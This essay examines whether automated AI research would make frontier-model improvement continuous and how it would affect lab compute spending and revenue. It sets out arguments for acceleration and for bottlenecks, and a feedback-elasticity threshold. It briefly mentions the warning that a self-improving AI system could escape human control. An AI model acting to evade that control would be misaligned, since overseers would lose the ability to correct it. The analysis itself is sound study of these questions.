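# Would automating AI research make model improvement continuous and change the economics of AI labs?

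## How frontier models are made, released and paid for

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to study. It is already common at frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

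Labs have improved their models in steps, with each new generation replacing the last. Some people expect automated research to make improvement continuous and to change what labs spend and earn. Others expect the same steps to come faster, still limited by computing power, data, testing and customers' habits. To judge between these views, it helps to know how labs make models now and which parts of the work are already continuous.

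### From idea to release

A model starts as a collection of research ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a different mix of training text or a better way to score answers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of lab staff, academics and officials, divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. In practice, the two jobs overlap a good deal.

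Labs first test most ideas on small models, which cost less to train. They train one model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cites this need to check whether methods scale as one reason experiments use most of a lab's computing power, or "compute".

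The next stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The lab decides the network's size and most of the training setup before the run starts, so a better design found partway through usually has to wait for the next run. During the run, the lab saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, any of which it can test or use.

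A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so the lab trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic check or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks are set in "environments", such as a broken program with tests that pass once the model has fixed it. One lab employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments, far more than one person could have written.

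This later stage, post-training, is more flexible than pretraining. A lab can add environments at any time and keep training the same base model. It can also produce a new flagship model this way without a training run of record size. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, used less computation in its final training than the earlier GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included.

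Labs test a model throughout this process. They run benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers, on checkpoints during training, and put the nearly finished model through longer safety tests. Toner and colleagues found that staff often use a new model in their own research before the public gets it. A model can therefore help build its successor before it has a release date. On release, the lab names and prices the model and opens it to customers. It may later release small updates under the same name, typically made by training the same base model a little more.

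Ideas, experiments, data work and much of the testing therefore already go on all year. Pretraining runs and releases are large, separate events, while post-training can be done continuously or in separate rounds. For improvement to become continuous, mainly pretraining and release would have to change.

### Three uses of computing power

A lab divides its chip time among three kinds of work, so time used for one is unavailable for the others. Training compute is used for the final run, including pretraining and post-training, that produces a model people use. Experiment compute is used to test ideas. Inference is the running of a trained model, either to answer customers or to power the lab's own research agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves).

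*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. It estimates 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the necessary figures. These estimates have wide error ranges. The rest of the money went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

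Serving customers is the other large use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after devoting more to research in 2024. Its total capacity roughly quadrupled over the year, so research compute grew even though research's share fell.

Outsiders know least about inference for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and note that almost no data exist on what labs spend on inference for research. Without the starting share, the growth rate doesn't show how large the share has become. A 100-fold rise would bring a share of 0.01% to 1%, and a share of 0.5% to 50%.

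### How a lab earns money

Labs sell access in two main ways. With a subscription, customers pay a fixed monthly fee, usually with limits on use. With per-token pricing, they pay for each token the model reads or writes, which suits businesses whose software calls the model thousands of times a day.

Anthropic relies heavily on usage charges, which brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.2 billion from subscriptions, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese-language analysis of the company's stock-market prospectus. Free users bring in no direct revenue, and Anthropic books the compute they use as a sales and marketing expense. Compute is the company's largest cost, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $11.6 billion of revenue, according to Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

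Labs also quote "run-rate revenue", which projects a recent month's revenue over a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. A lab with $1 billion in usage sales over those 28 days and $200 million in monthly subscription income would report $15.4 billion. A popular release can raise that figure within weeks, long before the lab has collected a year of income at that rate.

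### Measuring a better model

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the training process the estimate covers.

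Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab trains a model with four times as much compute as its predecessor, using methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. This measure treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable, which is only approximately true, since some evidence suggests that new methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones.

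The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute. The twelvefold rise above would therefore add 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points. Each equal gain in score requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, so a lab whose scores rise in a straight line is already multiplying its effective compute every year.

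The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. On software tasks, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

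### Definitions of recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines could build better machines goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". When AI systems improve the AI systems that follow them, the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, not just one program rewriting its own code, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains.

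Beyond that, definitions differ, and researchers at METR sort them by how much feedback each requires. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback from AI into AI development, and by that standard the process is well under way. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's essay, require a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic had not reached that point when the essay appeared in June 2026.

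Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Clark distinguishing two senses of the term: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity compounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also starts with a broad definition, which includes AI that assists its own research and development, and argues that full autonomy would make an explosive jump more likely. A lab executive who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun and a critic who calls it remote may therefore agree on the facts but define the term differently.

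Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their models for this reason. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly defines its threshold by the strength of the feedback rather than by any level of intelligence.

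### Automated, continuous and accelerating

People often conflate three claims about AI building AI: that AI does the research, that improvement is continuous, and that improvement accelerates. Three hypothetical labs illustrate how some of these can be true without the others.

| Lab | Who does the research | How customers get improvements | Index points gained in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
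| A | AI agents | One new model a year | 10, 10, 10 |
| B | People | A small update every week | 10, 10, 10 |
| C | People, with more chips each year | One new model a year | 10, 15, 22 |

Lab A has automated everything but still gathers its discoveries into one big training run a year. Each discovery is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the agents' growing skill. Lab B improves its model continuously, without automated research or acceleration. Lab C accelerates because investors keep buying it chips. Its acceleration is not self-sustaining, because it could stop if the investors stopped buying.

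Real labs resemble Lab C, which makes the effect of AI harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With staff and chips growing this quickly, faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused it.

Good's argument is weakest in its step from automation to acceleration. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, it follows only if each gain contributes enough to further progress to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Most experts at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe expected labs to use AI more and more in their research, but the group reached no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off.

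Automating AI research raises three questions. Would improvement become continuous? What would happen to separate releases and to the labs' costs and revenue? How much would each new model add to the research behind the next one and to customers' work?

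## The case that automated research makes improvement constant

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good's argument for an intelligence explosion followed almost directly from the definition.

The present-day argument starts from much less, models that do part of one job, and reaches constant improvement in six steps:

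1. AI research is mostly software work.
2. Models are becoming able to do that work.
3. Once one model can do it, thousands of copies can do it at the same time, day and night.
4. Each better model does the next round of research better.
5. Improvement therefore stops waiting for people.
6. The first lab to get there gains a commercial lead.

Outsiders could in principle check the claims about software work, models' abilities and copies against what happens inside labs today. The claim that each better model speeds up the next round is partly measured and partly extrapolated. The claims that people will no longer hold up improvement, and that the first lab to reach that point will pull ahead, are inferences about the future.

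Most of the people who make this case work at the labs. Favaro and Clark wrote Anthropic's essay for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. Dean Ball, a policy writer, made a similar case in early 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He was at OpenAI by November, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lab staff see evidence that outsiders don't, but their employers also gain if investors and customers believe them.

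### Research as software work

Ball describes AI research and engineering as mostly searching for optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. Much of this work is writing code. Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 look for new approaches. Both groups design experiments, write the code to run them and analyse the results.

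Favaro and Clark also argue that big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, have arrived years apart. In the years between, labs make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. These small gains add up. Ball cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that an individual lab's better methods get about four times as much out of the same compute each year.

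Data on how lab staff spend their time is not enough to show that automating most of the hours would automate most of the progress. A lab could spend 95% of its hours on code and experiments and still owe much of its success to the 5% it spends choosing what to try. Favaro and Clark raise this objection, and the strength of their case depends a good deal on how well it can be answered.

### What models can already do

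Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Favaro and Clark warn that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect a real training run to go 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative.

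In that test, people set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% in about a week. A group of agents scored 97% and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

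Choosing what to do next is harder. Favaro and Clark describe a test using 129 moments that Anthropic picked because its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at research judgement, but the test gives no reason to think they have caught up with good researchers.

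Clark estimates a 60% chance that a model able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI has set a target, which it could miss, of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both the estimate and the target concern what a model will be able to do, not how fast AI would then improve.

### Copies that work day and night

Hiring another good researcher is slow and expensive, while running another copy of a model requires only more chips. Labs offer their most sought-after staff pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which Ball takes as evidence that a shortage of talent is holding the labs back.

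Ball therefore expected each frontier lab's effective workforce to grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. Hyperdimensional describes OpenAI's plans to start with hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" and move to a fully automated workforce in about two years. The agents would not sleep, and each improvement in the underlying model would upgrade all of them at once.

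In the supervision experiment, the agents did far better than the two people, but they also worked about ten times as many hours. The agents put in 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working full-time for a week put in about 80 hours. The comparison therefore can't separate the agents' skill from the quantity of their work, though the distinction may not matter much to a lab that can afford the chips.

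Software can be copied and run overnight, but people disagree about how much the copies would add. In the most favourable case Ball considers, gains grow in proportion to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers would turn a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency into a fortyfold one. Ball thinks this is unlikely because human researchers may already be finding most of the gains worth having. Ball still expects automation to arrive and to bring at least a step up in the pace of progress, but does not commit to an explosion.

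### When improvement stops waiting for people

Favaro and Clark use "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves, so that "future versions of Claude could be continuously improved by Claude itself".

If an experiment finishes at three in the morning in a lab run by people, the result waits until someone arrives, reads it and decides what to do. In a lab run by agents, one agent reads it immediately, another writes the next experiment, and a third adds any successful change to the plan for the next model. Once a new checkpoint tests better than the agents' current model, the lab switches them to it, so more capable agents run the next experiment. None of this requires a public release, since labs already use new models internally first. Ball also doubts that automation will arrive as one recognisable event, and expects it to happen almost entirely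 out of public view.

Favaro and Clark think improvement would still compound even if models never learn to choose good research directions. In this cautious reading, setting directions takes a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, so each researcher can direct far more projects than before. But this argument only supports a large one-time gain. If direction-setting takes 5% of a project, a researcher freed from everything else can direct 20 projects instead of one. To go further, models have to take over some of the direction-setting or make people better at it.

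Favaro and Clark's bolder reading is that models will acquire research judgement as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% in the test of next steps is early evidence for this, though from a narrow set of cases. Favaro and Clark say nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce such judgement. They think AI will probably come to do most of the work at labs while people still set directions and judge results. They call a further step, full recursive self-improvement, plausible but not inevitable.

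In that further case, they expect the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute the AI systems have and how quickly those systems find ways to use it better. So even in the strongest version of the argument, the supply of chips would still limit improvement, though the supply of people no longer would.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. If such acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Cotra notes that this is much sooner than most outside researchers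 have projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress.

The reasoning is that better models speed up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. Cotra suggests that Anthropic's researchers may already do about a year's work in a month, and considers it a reasonable default assumption that the same work will take less and less time as models improve.

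A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could fit into a year. Suppose a lab now needs six months to make what used to be a year's progress, and each such step doubles its pace. The next step takes three months and the one after that six weeks, for a total of ten and a half months. All the later steps fit into the remaining six weeks, so the lab reaches superintelligence within the year no matter how many steps that takes.

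If each step raises the pace by only 10%, the same sum comes to five and a half years. If the steps don't raise the pace at all, each one takes six months, and the lab keeps improving at twice its earlier pace. All three labs start from the same doubled pace, so we can't tell which one a real lab resembles by measuring that pace.

An extrapolation of this kind therefore assumes a good deal:

- METR measured the doubling correctly, and AI is what sustains it.
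- AI's help grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Cotra notes that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the present pace.
- Experiments don't run short of compute. In the simple model Cotra uses, experiment compute matters about as much as researchers' labour, so quadrupling the labour alone only doubles the rate at which a lab finds better methods.
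- The trend continues all the way to superintelligence, with no ceiling on the way.

METR's assessment is evidence for the first of these. The others are inferences, and Cotra's claim is conditional, as the words "if" and "naive" in the sentence show.

### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

Anthropic filed its stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the prospectus's core business plan as "closing the loop", and treats the phrase as another name for recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

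A week later, Anthropic amended the document to warn investors that "we may imminently meet" the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation, not extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the difference. A lab could meet the threshold while people still chose every research direction, so meeting it would not mean that Anthropic had fully automated its research.

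Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Favaro and Clark warn that a self-improving system could escape human control, and they would like the world to have the option of slowing down. But they think a pause by one lab would mostly change which lab is ahead, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes a similar position in the filing and will not slow frontier development on its own.

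The commercial argument is that faster progress makes a head start more valuable. If progress runs twice as fast as before, a lab six months ahead of its rivals has a model that is better by what used to be a year's progress. If the pace is still rising, the gap in quality keeps widening even if rivals stay six months behind. The lead brings in money only if customers will pay for the better model and rivals can't quickly copy the leader's methods. Although being last is dangerous, being first may not be very profitable, because several labs could automate their research within weeks of one another and none would then have much of a lead to sell.

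## The case that progress quickens but stays bounded

A lab that automates most of its research will speed up, but it could then stay at the new pace for years. Some parts of research may be hard to automate, or may need inputs such as computing power that better software can't supply. Outside the labs, models may keep improving quickly while the organisations that use them change slowly. Either view could be right without the other.

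### The slowest part of the cycle

Suppose a lab needs ten days to test an idea. Its staff spend eight days on planning, coding and analysis, and wait two days for an experiment to run. If agents make the eight days of work instant, each test still takes two days. The lab then tests ideas five times as fast as before, and cleverer agents can't make it any faster, because only the experiment's running time is left.

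Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the original time goes to work that can't be sped up, and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k). If s is 0.2, making the rest ten times as fast gives a factor of 3.6, and making it a million times as fast gives almost exactly 5.

A lab can avoid some of the waiting by testing several ideas at once. But parallel experiments need more chips, and researchers often can't design one experiment until they have seen the result of another. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, even if AI supplied abundant research labour. One pointed to a backlog of experiments already waiting for compute.

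People may also be a bottleneck. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that predicts fast progress but no sudden explosion, lists taste, creativity and bureaucracy as things that could hold up the last 5% of a process. Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, the "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research could then move very fast with people still central to it.

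OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and "become the important bottlenecks to future progress" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote in August 2026, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

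The same limit can apply to the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute and AI reduces the compute for the one it can improve to zero, training needs half as much compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles and then stops improving, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". A growth spurt can also end at a natural ceiling. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

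### Automating the bottleneck

People who expect faster progress reply that the slow part will speed up too. In the most explosive scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI's boost to research productivity grows from about 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, because faster progress soon overcomes each bottleneck. Something similar has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

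Research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, is a harder test of this reply. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the parts that concern experiments. Models proposed experiments and drew conclusions on eight research problems, while one separate coding agent did all the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem. The best expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a wide error range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

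Better taste also eases a shortage of compute, since a lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model ranks proposed solutions and the research agent runs only the most promising ones. This improved the agent's results without changing the agent, although it can't reduce the compute that each experiment needs.

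So taste is not permanently exclusive to humans, at least for experiments with quick, clear results. Jaffe and Sherburn chose their problems partly because they gave such results, and they supplied the problems instead of asking models to find them. Their results also depend on the measure. The best models' advantage in compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

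### Harder ideas and low-hanging fruit

New ideas may get scarcer even for a lab with no bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others (2020), which found that steady growth took more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A 1% increase in the stock of past improvements raised the flow of new ones by much less than 1%.

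Suppose that figure is 0.5%, and that doubling research effort doubles the results. Once a lab has made its methods four times as efficient, the same effort adds twice as much efficiency each year as it used to. But the base is now four times as large, so the percentage growth rate has halved. The lab needs twice the research effort to restore the old rate.

People who expect acceleration reply that a better model, unlike a better variety of wheat, can supply the extra effort itself.

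How much a model helps depends on which ideas it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the improvements still to be made to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot can reach only the low ones. They write the share of apples left on the tree as

λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, h is people's effort multiplied by the speed at which they find apples, and a is the same product for robots. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and robots pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick.

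Suppose agents can reach only 60% of the possible improvements, and every $1 million spent on agents finds half of the reachable ones that remain. The first million finds 30% of all improvements, the second 15% and the third 7.5%. No amount of money gets the agents past 60%. This is why Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent may be as good as one person while two agents are not as good as two people. People find improvements more slowly at first, but they aren't limited to the same 60%.

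The lab's best plan is therefore to spend on agents until their returns fall to the human level, then go back to paying people, who continue to make progress at the same percentage rate as before. Each new model reaches higher than the last and gives the lab another one-time jump, but the long-run pace stays the same. If releases are frequent and people's discoveries open up new work for agents, these jumps could look like smooth progress.

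Cunningham and Shetty's evidence dates from early 2026 or before. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days to improve a program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy called the changes real but not yet ground-breaking. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, people had cut the time by 21% with a new training method called Muon, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. Newer models may well produce larger improvements.

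The apple-picking model allows for self-sustaining acceleration, because the improvements that agents find can extend the next generation's reach. If each doubling of the time horizon lets agents find enough improvements to more than double it again, progress speeds up without people. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach.

### Fast models and slow organisations

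In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, rather than treating the trials as a fixed obstacle. They criticise both people who defend existing institutions no matter what and people who expect superintelligence to sweep all institutions aside.

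Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argued that in safety-critical work, use lags decades behind invention.

Slow adoption could also hold back the labs. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that customers' use of models helps justify the cost of training new ones and shows labs where the current ones fall short. A lab whose models improve faster than customers can adopt them may struggle to pay for the next round of training.

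AI could get around some slow institutions, but physical and regulatory limits would remain. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of India's drug industry in the 1990s, which got past Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. That industry still needed years of trial and negotiation with regulators. AI agents could similarly trade with one another without waiting for human consumers to change their habits, but automated suppliers would still depend on power grids and permits.

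Labs have less reason than other industries to wait before using AI. Their staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses, as Toner and colleagues note, and develop new models with AI research in mind. AI research could therefore speed up for a long time while other industries change slowly.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Customers might see little benefit even if they adopt new models quickly, because a model can become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the wider economy pays for. Narrow capabilities are enough for each model to help improve the next. A lab can also check them easily, as Anthropic does when it tests whether a model can make training code faster.

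A hypothetical lab trains agents to speed up its own training code. The agents make thousands of attempts a night, and an automatic test scores each one. After a year, the lab can train a model for a tenth of the old cost, and its agents are better at this work than any engineer. The lab also sells a model that handles disputed insurance claims. A bad decision may come to light only months later, when a customer appeals, and the insurer keeps the records. The lab therefore has few scored examples to train on, and cheaper training barely improves the model. The insurer sees little change and has no reason to pay more, even though the lab's AI research has sped up.

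Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between work that is easy to check and work that is open-ended. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. If choosing and judging research is open-ended too, the gap could hold back AI research as well as customers' work.

Others expect narrow gains to spread to other fields. Some participants at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe thought it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research would be good at many other things. Agents that are very good at improving algorithms might, for instance, find a way to learn the insurance job from ten cases instead of ten thousand. Higher revenue from the jobs AI can already do would also pay for more compute and data. Other participants thought most industries would need their own costly data collection, along with trial and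 error that thinking cannot replace.

### Where the views part

Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle these disagreements, because each side can explain away the other's. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress can see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools. When models automate more tasks, people who expect a plateau can answer that those were the easy ones. Even so, evidence could answer some narrower questions:

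- As models improve, does the slowest step in a lab's research cycle get shorter? If the time from idea to tested result stops falling while agents keep improving, the lab has hit a bottleneck.
- Do people at labs run out of research work, or do they keep finding new tasks that agents can't do?
- With staff and compute held constant, does each new model add more to its successor than the previous one did?
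- If a lab doubles the number of agents on a problem, do they find nearly twice as much, or do they soon run out of improvements within their reach?
- How many examples does a model that excels at AI research need in order to learn an unrelated job?
- How long after a model becomes able to do a job do customers' costs or output change, and is that delay getting shorter?

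## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

Automation leads to lasting acceleration only if each improvement produces enough further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, greater efficiency makes the next AI model more capable, and a more capable AI model adds to research effort. They hold staff, chips and data fixed, so any acceleration in their model comes from AI itself.

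The strength of each link in the feedback loop is measured by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. Elasticities multiply along the loop. If a 1% increase in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% increase in capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then a 1% increase in efficiency raises research effort by 0.6%.

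### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

Efficiency also affects new discoveries directly. Past discoveries may give researchers more to build on, or leave them with fewer easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add this direct effect to the effect through AI. The total is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when a lab's existing efficiency rises by 1%.

The growth rate of efficiency is the flow of improvements divided by the current level of efficiency. When efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises if the flow more than doubles, stays the same if it exactly doubles, and falls if it less than doubles. The table shows how long three hypothetical labs take to double their efficiency four times if the first doubling takes each of them eight months.

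| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 11.3 months | 16 months | 22.6 months | Fading |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | Steady and exponential |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months | Accelerating |

The lab with a total of 0.5 never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless it adds staff or chips. Real labs have been adding both quickly, so their steady progress in recent years is compatible with a total below one.

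For the lab with a total of 1.5, all future doublings fit into about 27 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency at the end of that period. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would make the equation fail first. The paper also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than either of these, and it can be temporary, because the elasticities can change as a lab advances.

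### The 15% threshold

To turn the loop into something a lab could measure, let s be the direct effect of past efficiency on new discoveries. Let r be the response of new discoveries to research effort, e the response of research effort to capability, and c the response of capability to efficiency. Progress accelerates when

s + r × e × c > 1

Studies of past software progress put s below one. We can therefore subtract s from both sides and divide by 1 − s:

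[r / (1 − s)] × e × c > 1

The part in brackets is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if a lab raises its research effort by 1% and keeps it there. Measuring r and s separately is hard, but we can calculate their ratio from growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the yearly increase in effort is just enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. The return then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

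For the response of capability to efficiency they use the ECI's slope of 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. With these two values the condition becomes

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e > 0.15

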